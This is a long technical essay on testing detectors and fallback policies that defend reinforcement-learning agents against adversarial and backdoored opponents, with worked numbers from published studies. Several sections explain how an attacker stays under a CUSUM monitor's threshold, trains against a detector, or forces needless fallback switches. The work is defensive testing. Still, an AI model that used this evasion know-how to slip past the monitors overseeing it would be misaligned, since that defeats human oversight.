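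That behavior could help a victim that monitored its own play, since a victim that keeps missing better replies is probably being exploited. But the victim has to know what it would have earned from actions it didn't take, which a rock-paper-scissors player can work out and a humanoid runner can't. Detection was also slow. In that population, the strictest version took 2,025 rounds on average to raise its first alarm, and a version that tolerates a limited share of false findings took 1,248.

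A detector for robot games has no equilibrium to compare opponents against. Its definition of normal play comes from recorded opponents, so it will flag both a clumsy beginner and an unusually good newcomer as abnormal.

### A detector tested in two-player robot games

PolicyGuard, the detector for backdoored agents, monitors the victim's own behavior. Guo and Huang first record up to 200 steps from each of 20,000 games in an environment without triggers. A recurrent network summarizes each step, including the victim's action and what led up to it. They then fit a Gaussian process, a model that gives predictions with uncertainties, to predict the final reward from these summaries. The uncertainty is low for play similar to the recorded games and rises as play departs from them.

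The model takes complete games as input, but a detector has to work during a game, so PolicyGuard attaches the endings of recorded games to the steps played so far. It computes the uncertainty at the current step for each of these composite games and averages the middle half of the values. Detection got noticeably worse with fewer than 64 endings.

In the two-player games, PolicyGuard scored 0.896 in You Shall Not Pass, 0.895 in a race between humanoids, 0.881 in humanoid sumo and 0.766 in a race between ants. An earlier detector that sees the whole game before judging any step did better only in the ant race, where it scored 0.781. Guo and Huang evaluated only the first four steps after each trigger. A backdoored agent in these games typically needs ten or more bad steps in a row to lose, so an alarm within those four steps would usually come in time to help.

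The setting is only partly relevant to adversarial policies, because a backdoor attacker tampers with the victim's training and an adversarial policy cannot. PolicyGuard might still detect a runner that starts to stumble for no visible reason, but Guo and Huang did not test that.

Scores around 0.88 are also weaker evidence here than they seem. They measure how often a random triggered step looks more abnormal than a random normal step, which is a poor guide to how the detector performs when false alarms must be rare. Guo and Huang report error rates for only two Atari games, under a different attack. PolicyGuard caught 75% of triggered steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, while flagging about 10% of normal steps. At that rate, even if a game had only 20 effectively independent steps, about 88% of normal games would have at least one false alarm.

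Putting a CUSUM behind a detector like PolicyGuard would help a good deal because it accumulates evidence across steps. If the scores of normal and triggered steps followed two bell curves of equal width, PolicyGuard's average of 0.859 in the two-player games would correspond to catching 21% of triggered steps at a false-alarm rate of 1% per step. Averaging the scores over four independent steps would raise that to 76% at the same false-alarm rate. The real gain would be smaller because neighboring steps in a game are far from independent.

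Guo and Huang did try attackers that knew about the detector. In the humanoid race and You Shall Not Pass, they added noise to the victim's normal actions until the detector's uncertainty matched that of ordinary play, then trained backdoored agents to respond to the trigger with these noisy actions. The agents did not learn the backdoor until the attacker had poisoned more than 40% of the training data, twice the usual share. Above 40%, the backdoor worked, but the agent played worse without the trigger and the uncertainty rose well above normal. In Breakout, they optimized the trigger pattern against the detector, which still scored 0.837.

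These results are encouraging, but they cover only a limited kind of adaptation. In both cases the attacker optimized against one version of the detector and then faced an updated one, so the defender moved last. The attacker also didn't learn from its wins and losses against the detector.

### What to record

The most useful figure is the share of attacks the detector catches at a fixed rate of false alarms per game. A tester can fix that rate at 3% by finding the highest score (or running sum, with CUSUM) in each recorded normal game and choosing the threshold that only 3% of those games exceed. This works however strongly neighboring steps resemble each other, because it counts false alarms by game. With 1,000 normal games, the true false-alarm rate would be within about one percentage point of 3%. Applying the same threshold to the attackers' games gives the detection rate d used in the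 break-even calculation.

An alarm that comes after the runner has lost its balance shouldn't count toward d, so the tester needs to know when a game becomes unwinnable. In a simulator, the tester can easily measure this by saving the state at regular intervals during an attacked game, letting the fallback take over from each saved state, and finding the last point from which it still usually wins. The tester can then report the share of games in which the alarm came before that point. Average delay is a poor substitute because it may not resemble the delay in any game. For example, nine alarms after 5 steps and one after 300 average about 35 steps.

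False alarms need the most care, because the false-alarm rate on familiar opponents is a poor guide to the rate on new ones. One way to measure the rate on new opponents is to fit the detector on all normal opponents but one, count the alarms against the one left out, and repeat for each opponent. The set should include strong opponents, ideally some trained with a different algorithm, since these are the most likely to beat the fallback. The tester should report the highest rate against any opponent as well as the average, because an attacker could learn to trigger alarms by copying an opponent that does so unintentionally.

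Normal opponents that are new to the detector can raise the break-even share considerably. The 1.1% figure in the You Shall Not Pass example assumed perfect detection and false alarms in 3% of games. Suppose half of the normal opponents are new to the detector and trigger an alarm in 60% of their games. The overall false-alarm rate is then 31.5%, and the break-even share rises to 10.3%. Fitting the detector on more opponents would lower the break-even share again, but it would also widen the range of play that counts as normal, which would make it easier for an attacker to avoid detection.

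## Train an attacker that wins while looking normal

The next test trains an adaptive attacker against the complete defended agent. It measures how often the attacker can beat the main policy before the detector reacts, and how much strength the attacker gives up to stay unnoticed.

### One fixed policy with a memory

When the detector and fallback are frozen, the attacker still faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2026) make the same point in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing*, about attackers who feed false traffic reports to navigation apps.

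To train such an attacker well, the tester has to know exactly what the victim's memory contains. For a victim with a CUSUM detector, it holds the running sum S and a marker g that records whether the main policy or the fallback is in control. From state s, one step goes as follows:

1. The victim draws its action b from policy g, and the attacker chooses its action a.
2. The game moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a, b).
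3. The detector scores the victim's new observation as x and sets S′ = max(0, S + x − k).
4. If S′ exceeds h, g′ becomes "fallback". Otherwise g′ equals g.

The probability of reaching any combination (s′, S′, g′) depends only on (s, S, g) and a. An attacker that receives S and g as extra inputs can therefore plan around the alarm as it plans around the edge of the ring. If the victim's policies are recurrent, their hidden states should also be included in the memory.

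*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) assumes a victim that runs the best possible statistical test on everything it has seen, so the attacker's state has to include the victim's whole history of observations and actions. CUSUM compresses that history into one number, so it takes little compute to run and is easy for an attacker to plan against.

A real attacker may not know S. It can compute S if it has a copy of the detector and can reconstruct what the victim sees. If the detector reads activations, the attacker also needs the victim's weights. Without these, it can use a recurrent policy and learn from its results, or fit a stand-in detector to recordings of normal play. The tester owns the agent and can pass S to the attacker, which makes the test harder. A defense that passes this test doesn't depend on secrecy.

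The defender can also hide part of the memory by drawing the threshold h at random at the start of each game. The attacker still faces a fixed process, but it can no longer observe how close it is to an alarm, so it has to leave a margin or accept some alarms.

### Three ways to train the attacker

The simplest method is to train the attacker end-to-end against the defended agent, with a reward that depends only on whether it wins or loses. The attacker learns to look normal only if that helps it win. Eghtesad and colleagues rely on the same effect. They removed earlier work's limit on the size of the attack because the attack stops when it is detected, which already gives the attacker a reason to limit itself.

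End-to-end training can fail because almost everything the attacker tries early on raises the alarm. The attacker then loses whatever it does and never learns which attacks would have worked against the main policy. One remedy is to start with a very high detection threshold and lower it as the attacker improves, as long as the last stage of training and the whole evaluation use the threshold in the specification.

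A second method subtracts a penalty of λ times the detector's score from the reward. This gives the attacker feedback at every step but requires choosing λ. The attacker trips the alarm if λ is too small and stops attacking if λ is too large. Penalizing every score also discourages short bursts that would never raise an alarm, so a penalty that starts only when S comes near h should work better. Training with several values of λ produces a curve of win rate against detection rate.

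The third method sets a hard limit. The attacker minimizes the victim's reward on the condition that some measure of abnormality, D, stays below a limit ε. Franzmeyer and colleagues do this with dual ascent, which adjusts the penalty weight automatically:

λ ← max(0, λ + α · (D − ε)),

where α is a small step size. While the attacker exceeds the limit, λ grows and abnormality becomes more expensive. Once it is safely below the limit, λ shrinks and the attacker can be more aggressive. The limit can also be built into the attacker's policy, by letting it depart from normal play only some of the time.

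The last two methods optimize a proxy for what the tester cares about. An attacker with a low score may still lose, so the final measurement for all three methods is the win rate against the complete agent at the specified threshold.

### How much abnormal play CUSUM lets through

Suppose the allowance k is 0.5 and the limit h is 5. An attacker whose steps all score 1.5 adds 1 to the sum at each step. The sum equals the limit at step 5 and exceeds it at step 6, which raises the alarm.

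Now suppose only every third step scores 1.5 and the others score 0. The sum rises to 1, falls to 0.5 and then to 0, and repeats. It never passes 1, so the alarm never sounds, however long the game lasts.

More generally, the scores over n steps can add up to h + k·n without an alarm. In a 500-step game that is 255 points, enough for 170 abnormal steps at 1.5 each, or 34% of the game. In a 20-step game it is 15 points, enough for 10 abnormal steps, or 50% of the game. Short games favor the attacker because the fixed limit h is spread over fewer steps.

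An attacker that knows S can also time its attacks. It can play normally until the runner is off balance, attack for five steps in a row, and then play normally for ten more steps while the sum falls. Five steps might be enough to trip a humanoid, but they are unlikely to decide a long positional game like Go.

This example makes evasion look easier than it is because real scores vary even when the opponent behaves normally. The table below adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 to every score and gives the average time to an alarm, using a standard CUSUM approximation.

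| Share of steps with an average score of 1.5 | Average steps to an alarm (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|
| None | 940 |
| 1 in 10 | 280 |
| 1 in 5 | 100 |
| 1 in 3 | 38 |
| All | 6 |

With noise, the detector catches the one-in-three attacker after 38 steps on average. But the first row shows an alarm every 940 steps in normal play, which means a false alarm in about 41% of 500-step games. Lowering that share to 3% requires a limit of about 7.9, and at that limit the detector catches the one-in-ten attacker in about 20% of 500-step games and the one-in-five attacker in about 71%. An evading attacker in a long game therefore has to attack sparingly, and end-to-end training should find roughly how often it can attack.

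### How long the best possible detector would need

Even a better test than CUSUM is limited by how much evidence each step contains. The usual measure of that evidence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. We calculate it in nats by taking the natural logarithm of how much more likely each observation is under normal play than under attack, then averaging over the victim's observations against a normal opponent. A divergence of 0.01 nats per step is small. It corresponds to shifting a bell-shaped score by 0.14 standard deviations, well under the 0.5 that the CUSUM above ignores.

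The betting test from the soccer experiment would take about 350 steps to detect such an attack. For a 3% false-alarm rate, the stake has to grow to 33 times its starting value, so its natural logarithm has to rise by 3.5, and it rises by 0.01 per step.

A cleverer test cannot do much better. Franzmeyer and colleagues cite a standard bound that relates a test's two error rates, false alarms α and misses β, to the total divergence D:

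α · log(α / (1 − β)) + (1 − α) · log((1 − α) / β) ≤ D.

With both error rates at 3%, the left side of the inequality is 3.27, so at 0.01 nats per step any detector needs at least about 327 steps. Solving the inequality for β gives the largest share of attacks any detector could catch in a game of a given length at a 3% false alarm rate.

| Steps in the game | Most attacks any detector can catch (calculated) |
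|---|---|
| 5 | 12% |
| 20 | 26% |
| 100 | 69% |
| 330 | 97% |

These limits apply to any detector, even one designed for the exact attack it faces. In a 20-step game, a victim facing an attack this subtle would do better to combine evidence across games. That works only if the same opponent returns, so an attacker that plays each victim once will usually escape detection.

The calculation does not show whether an attacker can win on 0.01 nats per step, which depends on how fragile the main policy is.

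### An attacker that controls its agent part of the time

In *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker with only partial control of the victim's opponent, as when a hijacked agent resists. At every step, the opponent follows the adversarial policy with probability ε and its normal policy otherwise. Setting ε = 1 gives the 2019 attack. The researchers trained the adversarial policy under this mixture, so it learned to do damage with only the steps it controls.

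They tested it in RoboSumo, where robot ants, bugs and spiders try to push each other out of a ring. At an equal win rate, an attacker with ε = 0.2 shifted the victim's observations much less than an unconstrained attacker did. The shift also shrank as ε fell from 1 to 0.7 to 0.3, on all three measures of distance between distributions that they tried.

The appendix gives weaker evidence that the constrained attacker looks normal. It lists ten of the observation features that vary most in each condition. The constrained and unconstrained attackers' lists each share six features with the list from normal play for spiders, and nine for ants. The constrained attacker looks clearly more normal only for bugs, where it shares eight features and the unconstrained attacker shares five. The lists are a crude measure because they ignore how much each feature varies, but a detector that relied on which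 features vary most would often have spotted the constrained attacker at least as well as the unconstrained one.

Stealth lowered the attacker's score. Against a victim with no defense, the attacker scored 0.90 with full control, 0.78 at ε = 0.7 and 0.59 at ε = 0.3. A tie counts as half a win, so 0.5 is an even match, and the attacker kept only about a quarter of its advantage at ε = 0.3. The equal-win-rate comparison probably matched the constrained attacker with an unconstrained one that was weaker than the best available, since the best one would have won more often.

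Liu and colleagues also prove that a small ε guarantees a small effect. The first bound limits how much the victim's expected total reward can change:

change in value ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)².

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a common choice, the largest possible total reward is 100 and the bound is 20,000·ε. Once ε reaches 0.005, the bound is at least as large as the biggest possible change in total reward, so it no longer limits that change.

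The second bound limits the shift in the distribution of states the victim visits to 2γε / (1 − γ), or 198·ε at γ = 0.99. This distance cannot exceed 2, so the bound stops being informative at about ε = 0.01. The experiments used values of ε from 0.2 upward, where neither bound is informative. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the first bound may be loose when γ is close to 1. The evidence for stealth in RoboSumo therefore comes only from the measured shifts.

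A different calculation gives a more useful guarantee. Because the opponent plays normally with probability 1 − ε, no action can be less than 1 − ε times as likely as in normal play. The divergence per step is then at most −log(1 − ε), whatever the adversarial policy does. Liu and colleagues prove that the victim's view of the game cannot diverge by more than the opponent's actions do, so the limit carries over to a detector that reads the victim's observations. With both error rates at 3%, the fewest steps in which any detector could succeed are:

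- about 325 steps at ε = 0.01
- about 31 steps at ε = 0.1
- about 9 steps at ε = 0.3.

These are minimums, and a real detector would need longer. At ε = 0.3, the attacker can count on going unnoticed for only a few steps. It may well last much longer, but we can't tell how long from distances between distributions alone. That would take an experiment with a running detector.

Partial control is easy to add to a test because it requires only a normal opponent to mix with, such as the self-play blocker in You Shall Not Pass. Mixing policies may work better for ants and spiders than for humanoids, because a humanoid that switches policies from one step to the next may fall over by itself.

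### Attacks that falsify what the victim sees

Franzmeyer and colleagues directly limited how detectable the attack could be. Their attacker changes the victim's observations to minimize the victim's reward while keeping the divergence between attacked and normal play, as the victim sees it, within ε. At ε = 0, the attack is undetectable in principle, and they call it a perfect illusory attack.

A two-state example shows how an undetectable attack can still do harm. The environment starts in state A a third of the time and state B two thirds of the time. The victim sees the state, picks one of two actions, and the game ends. Without an attack, the victim's average reward is 1. An attacker that always reports the wrong state reduces this to 0, but the victim now sees A two thirds of the time, which it will notice after enough games.

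The perfect attacker lies more selectively. It always reports B when the state is A, and it reports A half of the time when the state is B. The victim still sees A in a third of games and B in two thirds, exactly as before. Its average reward falls to 1/6. (The figures fit a reward of 2 for the right action in A and 0.5 in B, so the attacker spends its lies where they cost the victim most.)

The main experiments used four standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a pendulum, and making two simulated robots, Hopper and HalfCheetah, move forward. The victim combined an anomaly detector from earlier work with a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test, set to raise false alarms in 3% of episodes. The attackers could change each observation by up to a fixed amount. The unconstrained attacker learned only to minimize the victim's reward. The constrained attacker also had a limit on divergence,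 which the experimenters set for each task to suit the detector's sensitivity.

The table gives results for the larger of the two observation limits. The last column, calculated from the rewards, shows the constrained attacker's damage as a share of the unconstrained attacker's.

| Task | Reward without attack | Unconstrained attack: reward (detected) | Constrained attack: reward (detected) | Share of damage kept |
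|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 500 | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | over 99% |
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | 66% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 67% |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 (96%) | −261 (1.6%) | 71% |

The detector caught nearly every unconstrained attack, but it flagged constrained attacks about as often as normal play, or less often. The constraint reduced the damage by at most about a third and made training take about twice as long.

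In these experiments, Franzmeyer and colleagues scored an attacker at zero in every episode that the detector flagged, which assumes a fallback that defeats every attack. Under that rule, the unconstrained attacks are almost useless. With a real fallback, some of them would keep part of their effect, and the gap between unconstrained attackers and those trained to look normal would be smaller.

Ten graduate students also watched short video clips of the pole and the pendulum, and marked those that seemed to show a different system from the introductory video. They marked 81% of clips with an unconstrained learned attack, 32% with a constrained one, and 34% with no attack. The higher rate for unconstrained attacks is convincing even with ten judges. The study found no clear difference between constrained attacks and normal clips, but with so few judges, who wrongly marked about a third of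 the normal clips, it would have missed a moderate difference.

### What an opponent in a game can copy

The training method carries over to games, where an opponent can limit the divergence between what the victim sees against it and against a normal opponent, with dual ascent setting the penalty weight. The main result does not, because an opponent can't falsify the victim's observations.

In the perfect illusory attack on the control tasks, the attacker shows the victim a mirror image of the true starting position, then feeds it a simulation of how the system would respond from there. Every observation is consistent with the victim's own actions, so the victim sees an ordinary episode while the real pole falls over.

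In You Shall Not Pass, the runner sees its own fall, so an attacker that changes the results of games also changes what the runner observes. An undetectable attacker, one that produced exactly the same observations as a normal blocker, would win only as often as the normal blocker, which is 47% of the time.

This sets a minimum on how far an attacker must diverge from normal play to win more often. The runner won 53% of its games against the normal blocker and 14% against the adversarial one, a divergence of 0.42 nats per game. No opponent that wins 86% of its games can diverge less than that from the normal blocker. To reach this minimum, the attack would have to make the runner fall in the way it normally falls, only more often. The 2019 blocker lay in a heap instead, so its divergence was higher.

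The attacker's minimum departure from normal play is small enough to worry a defender who has only one game. At 0.42 nats, no detector with a 3% false-alarm rate could catch more than 42% of the attacker's games, even if it saw how they ended. Evidence adds up over several games, but a victim that looked only at its own results would need at least eight against the same attacker to bring both its false-alarm and missed-attack rates down to 3%. These limits are calculated from the win rates, and an actual attacker would probably have to look much less normal than this to win so often.

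The argument compares the attacker with one known normal opponent, which is the most favorable case for the defender. If the victim meets many kinds of normal opponent, the attacker can copy whichever gives it the best starting point. A detector also uses only part of the evidence, perhaps a few features or a short window, and the attacker needs to look normal only in that part.

Much of the 0.42 nats may come during the fall itself, when an alarm is too late to help. An attacker with a well-chosen objective would concentrate its abnormal behavior at the decisive moment, and a limit on the total divergence over a game does not prevent this. A tester who wants to model such an attacker should penalize only the alarms that come while the victim can still win.

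The measured losses from looking normal are consistent with this argument. An attacker that falsified the victim's observations kept at least two thirds of its damage, while the RoboSumo attacker, which could only move its own body, lost about three quarters of its advantage at ε = 0.3. The comparison is rough because the two experiments limited their attackers differently, but it would make sense for evasion to be harder when the victim sees the game accurately.

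### An adaptive attack on a detect-and-denoise defense

In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) tested a complete defense, including a detector, against attackers that knew about it. The attackers again falsify observations. A recurrent network learns to reproduce normal observations, and the detector raises an alarm if any number in the network's output differs from the incoming observation by more than a threshold. A second network then estimates the true observation, and the unchanged policy acts on the estimate.

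This fallback reduces performance only slightly. Without an attack, the defended agents kept between 91% and 100% of their reward on five robot tasks with two policies each. Because the fallback is the same policy with slightly blurred observations, false alarms do little harm and the detector can be sensitive. False alarms may do more harm in games, since the masked runner won only 22% of the time against a normal blocker.

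The adaptive attackers had access to both networks. Three of the four kinds of attack used the penalty method, computing each false observation from the defended policy with an added term that kept the detector's error low. The fourth trained an attack policy with the defense in place, which is close to end-to-end training.

In the worst case, on a four-legged walker, the defended victim earned a reward of 3,516 against an attacker that did not know about the defense. An attacker that did know reduced this by 28%, which works out to about 2,530, compared with 603 with no defense. On that evidence, the defense holds up well.

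The other results suggest that the adaptive attacks were weak. When the attacker adapted, the victim's reward rose in 23 of the 40 combinations of task, policy and attack, in one case by 63%. An adaptive attacker can always use the old attack, so if it does worse, its training or optimization has failed.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the increases to the difficulty of fooling the policy and the detector together, and to the randomness in both networks, which makes the attacker's calculations noisy. Both explanations are plausible, but a more patient attacker could reduce both obstacles, for example by averaging over many random draws before each change. The 28% is therefore a lower bound on the damage an adaptive attacker can do. A tester can catch this problem with little extra work by always including the best fixed attacker among the starting points for adaptive training, and by treating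 any adaptive attacker that ends up weaker than its starting point as a failed run.

### Train the detector against evaders

A defender who has trained an evading attacker can use it to improve the detector, but the attacker will then adapt to the new detector, and so on. Eghtesad and colleagues treat this as a zero-sum game between attacker and detector and look for its equilibrium with a method called policy-space response oracles. Each side keeps a growing collection of policies:

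1. Play every attacker in the collection against every detector and record the results.
2. Find the equilibrium of this small game, which is usually a random mixture of policies for each side.
3. Train a new attacker against the mixture of detectors, and a new detector against the mixture of attackers.
4. Add both to the collections and repeat until new policies stop helping.

The result is a mixture of detectors, and the victim would draw one at random for each game. This also hides part of the victim's memory from the attacker. Eghtesad and colleagues report that the resulting policies came close to an equilibrium and beat the baselines for both sides.

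Their detector receives a fixed penalty for each false alarm, because otherwise it could do well by raising the alarm constantly. A detector for a game-playing victim doesn't need a separate penalty. It can train on the victim's overall win rate against a mix of attackers and normal opponents, where a false alarm lowers the win rate if the fallback plays worse than the victim's usual policy. Their model also assumes that an alarm stops the attack for good. In a game where the fallback can lose, training would have to include the actual fallback.

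Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, give the most detailed numbers on what such training achieves. Their attacker is a simulated social media account of the kind governments run to spread propaganda, not a player in a game, but the structure is similar. The account chooses the emotion, type and timing of each post, and after every post a detector decides whether to flag the account, clear it or keep watching.

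Accounts and detectors trained against each other in ten separate contests, with different starting policies and goals for the accounts. One detector then trained on all the resulting accounts, from easiest to hardest to catch. It missed 15% of the adaptive accounts, with 10% false alarms, while a detector trained only on archived campaigns missed 43%, with 12% false alarms. Both took about the same number of steps to decide.

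A detector trained against one kind of evader can fail against another. Tian and Rizoiu measured accuracy with a score on which guessing gets about 0.5. A detector trained against accounts that began by copying real ones scored 0.75 against that kind, but 0.31 against accounts that had first practiced evading a fixed detector. A detector trained on every kind scored 0.83 and 0.78 against the same two kinds. Its score against the hardest accounts also depended on training order, at 0.70 when it trained on the accounts in random order and 0.63 when it trained on the hardest first.

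After training, Tian and Rizoiu froze the hardened detector and trained new evaders against it from each starting point. These got past it 18% to 23% of the time, compared with 15% before. The increase is modest, which suggests that the detector had learned something more general than the habits of its training opponents. But each new evader had only 100 rounds of updates and made just three choices per post. In the 2019 attack, an attacker with a humanoid body chose 17 numbers at every step and trained for 20 million steps. Testers should give a fresh attacker in a game at least as much training as the attackers used for hardening, run several random seeds, and report the worst result.

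The experiment also measured how much engagement accounts lost by evading detection. Accounts that had practiced drawing reactions gained about 45 points of predicted engagement per post when they trained only for engagement, and about 19 when they trained only to avoid detection. Training only for engagement generally made accounts easier to catch, because they learned the rapid, emotional reposting that had exposed the archived campaigns. The 2019 blocker has the same problem, because its most effective trick is also its most conspicuous.

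Hardening a game-playing victim's detector can succeed without catching every attacker, as long as those it misses play so close to normally that they win only about as often as a normal opponent would. But a detector trained on near-normal attackers learns to treat near-normal play as suspicious, and the false alarms will fall mostly on strong opponents that were missing from its normal data. Every round of hardening should therefore repeat the false-alarm test on normal opponents that the detector has never seen.

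## Train an attacker that provokes needless switches

An attacker that can't avoid detection may do better by triggering the fallback on purpose. In You Shall Not Pass, a blocker could flail at the start of the game until the detector raises an alarm, then block well. If the fallback is the masked runner, it has to get past a competent blocker that it can't see.

### When a forced switch pays

Let u be the attacker's win rate when it plays normally against the main policy, and w its win rate when it plays normally against the fallback. Let q be the chance that the odd behavior raises an alarm, and c the win probability that the odd behavior costs, for example because a flailing blocker loses its position. Forcing the switch pays when

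q · (w − u) > c.

Gleave and colleagues measured u and w, though they were not studying this attack. Their normal blocker won 47% of its games against the normal runner and 78% against the masked one, so forcing a switch could raise that blocker's win rate by up to 31 points if doing so didn't hurt its play. That 78% is close to the 86% that the adversarial blocker wins when it goes undetected. If flailing triggers the detector in only 80% of games, it can lower the blocker's win rate by almost 25 points and still leave the blocker better off overall. The 31-point and 25-point figures are calculated from win rates in separate matchups, and no blocker in those matchups forced a switch.

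By the same win rates, an attacker should stop hiding once the detector catches it in time in more than about 9% of games. The adversarial blocker wins 86% of games without an alarm but only 1% against the masked runner, so above that threshold an attacker wins more often by forcing the switch, provided that doing so doesn't put it at a disadvantage. A better detector therefore does little against an attacker that can also block well, because the attacker can force the switch instead of hiding.

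The 31 points could be too high, because the runner can still see until the alarm and may slip past a flailing blocker. They could also be too low, because the normal blocker had never trained against a masked runner, and an attacker can. The attacker can also time the alarm so that the runner changes policy in mid-stride and stumbles. Some attacks don't depend on what the runner sees. When Gleave and colleagues trained new attackers against a retrained runner, the attackers lay on the ground and tripped it, which might work just as well on a runner that can't see them.

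Raising the alarm is easy because the attacker doesn't have to be subtle. With a CUSUM allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 7.9, which gives false alarms in about 3% of 500-step games, an attacker scoring 1.5 per step triggers the alarm in eight steps, and one scoring 4 triggers it in three. Doubling the limit would delay the second attacker by only two more steps, and would give an attacker trying to avoid detection much more room.

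A test's scoring rule can also hide this attack. Franzmeyer and colleagues gave the attacker zero in every flagged episode, as a middle ground between victims that do nothing after an alarm and victims that shut down or call in security. Under that rule, the attacker scores nothing by forcing an alarm. A tester looking for forced fallbacks has to let the real fallback take over after an alarm, play every game to the end, and count who won.

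### Building the attacker

The simplest version needs no training. The tester takes a strong normal opponent, makes it move at random for the first few steps, and then lets it play as usual. A detector that reads the victim's activations should react to the random steps. With the alarm disabled, any drop in the opponent's win rate caused by the random steps is c. Enabling the alarm then shows how much win rate the opponent gains from the switch. Repeating this with 5, 10 and 20 random steps takes little time and may be enough to reject a defense.

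Forcing a fallback only helps an attacker that can beat the fallback, so this attack takes more skill than the original one. The 2019 blocker almost never beat the masked runner. The 2019 attackers trained only briefly from random weights, which was enough to find a trick but probably not enough to learn to block. A trained attacker therefore needs to start from a stronger policy, which is easy to get when strong opponents are public, as they were for these games.

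Training against the complete agent from the first step is also likely to fail, because odd behavior only pays off once the attacker knows how to use the switch. The tester can teach these in reverse order:

1. Save game states from just after an alarm, and train the attacker from there against the fallback.
2. Move the starting point back to the beginning of the game and continue training, so that the attacker looks for the cheapest way to reach those states.

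The attacker's reward should depend only on winning. A bonus for triggering the detector would produce an attacker that triggers it whether or not this helps it win.

The tester should then report how often the best attackers beat the main policy alone, the fallback alone, and the complete agent. If the complete agent does worse than either policy alone, the weakness is in the switch.

### How long the fallback should last

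The attacker gives up some chance of winning once to force a switch, but it benefits for as long as the fallback lasts. If the runner wears the mask for r games after an alarm, forcing a switch helps the attacker when r times 31 percentage points exceeds the chance it gave up. Suppose the attacker has to lose a whole game to raise the alarm, giving up its 47% chance of winning that game. With one masked game afterward, it wins 39% of games on average, which is worse than the 47% it would win by playing normally. With two masked games, it wins 52%. If the switch lasts for the rest of the match, losing the first game to force it raises the attacker's average win rate in any match of three or more games.

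Often the attacker won't have to sacrifice anything. If the alarm comes too late to save the runner, the attacker wins with its trick and then faces the masked runner in the next game. The table shows results for 20-game matches under different rules. It assumes that the detector always catches the trick but too late, that it raises a false alarm in 3% of games against normal blockers, and that the win rates measured by Gleave and colleagues hold throughout. The attacker in the second column uses its trick in every game, while the one in the third column uses it only against the unmasked runner and otherwise blocks normally.

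| After an alarm, the runner wears the mask | Attacker that repeats its trick wins | Attacker that also exploits the mask wins | Points lost against normal blockers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 86% | 86% | 0 |
| For the next game | 44% | 82% | 0.9 |
| For the next four games | 18% | 80% | 3.0 |
| Until a game passes without an alarm | 5% | 82% | 0.9 |
| For the rest of the match | 5% | 78% | 7.4 |
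| In a random third of the remaining games | 59% | 59% | 2.5 |
| In every game, with no detector | 1% | 78% | 31 |

A permanent switch almost completely stops the attacker that repeats its trick, but the one that exploits the mask still wins 78% of its games, only eight points less than with no defense. False alarms also do the most harm under this rule, a loss of 7.4 points.

Returning to the main policy after a fixed number of games reduces the loss from playing the fallback, but it gives the attacker more chances to provoke a needless switch. The attacker can also count games, so it knows exactly when the main policy will return.

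Returning to the main policy based on evidence looks better than either. An attacker that keeps using its trick keeps the runner masked, while a normal blocker that set off a false alarm faces the normal runner again after one game. But the attacker controls the evidence. If it wants the main policy back, it can play a normal game, which it wins 78% of the time anyway, and then use its trick again.

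If the runner can return in the middle of a game, the detector's memory matters too. Suppose the runner returns when the CUSUM falls back to zero, which takes about 16 steps from the limit at an average score of 0. An attacker can keep the fallback in place by behaving oddly for ten steps and scoring 10 on each. This pushes the sum to 95, which takes 190 steps of normal play to clear. The designer can prevent this by capping the sum at the limit. The attacker then has to keep behaving oddly, for example by scoring 4.5 on one step in nine, and that may spoil its blocking.

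### Why a good fallback can silence the detector

To return from the fallback based on evidence, the defense also needs a detector that still works while the fallback is in control. *Detection—Control Games under Hidden Modes* (Nguyen and Zhu, 2026) analyzes a control system that can change without warning from a normal mode to a compromised one. A detector estimates the probability of each mode from sensor readings, and a controller uses the estimate to keep the system steady. The model has no attacker, and the game is between the detector and the controller, which have different objectives.

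The two modes are easiest to tell apart when the system is moving, because it moves differently in each. A strong controller keeps the system close to its target in either mode, so the expected movements are nearly the same and each reading gives little evidence of which mode the system is in. Nguyen and Zhu prove an upper limit on how much the detector's belief can change in one step, and the limit shrinks as the controller gets better at keeping the system steady in both modes. They call this effect resilience-induced blindness.

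In simulations of 600 steps, more aggressive controllers generally kept the system closer to its target when the mode never changed. When the mode switched back and forth, several gentler controllers did better than the most aggressive one because the detector picked up the changes sooner. Giving each reading four to eight times its normal weight shortened the detection delays and partly restored the more aggressive controllers' advantage. The reversal is a tendency, since random noise hid it in some runs, and the proof covers only linear systems with bell-shaped noise.

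The delays also depended on the detector's confidence before the mode changed. The same applies to a game-playing victim that uses Bayes' rule to estimate whether its opponent is attacking. Going from 99% confidence in an attack to 99% confidence in normal play takes 9.2 nats of evidence, and starting from 99.9999% takes twice as much. Capping the detector's confidence has the same effect as capping the CUSUM.

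The masked runner is an extreme case of this blindness, because its activations carry almost no information about the opponent until the two touch. A detector that read them would classify the opponent as normal and return control to the main policy while the adversarial blocker was still lying on the ground. The detector therefore has to keep reading the unmasked observations or the main network's activations.

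### Random switching

Every rule so far lets the attacker work out which policy it will face, but a runner that chooses at random does not. If the runner wears the mask in a share m of games and the attacker can't tell which, the trick wins 86 − 85m percent of the time and normal blocking wins 47 + 31m percent. The two are equal when m is 34%, and then the attacker wins about 57% of its games whichever it chooses. This is why the random rule in the table uses the mask in a third of games. It loses most of the protection against an attacker that repeats its trick, but does much better against one that adapts.

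The benefit depends on the blocker not knowing which policy the runner is using, and the blocker may soon find out. It could step sideways at the start and watch whether the runner adjusts its path. If it could tell immediately, it would choose the right response every time and win about 83% of the games. The 57% figure also covers only two ways of playing, and an attacker trained against the random mixture might find a third that beats both policies.

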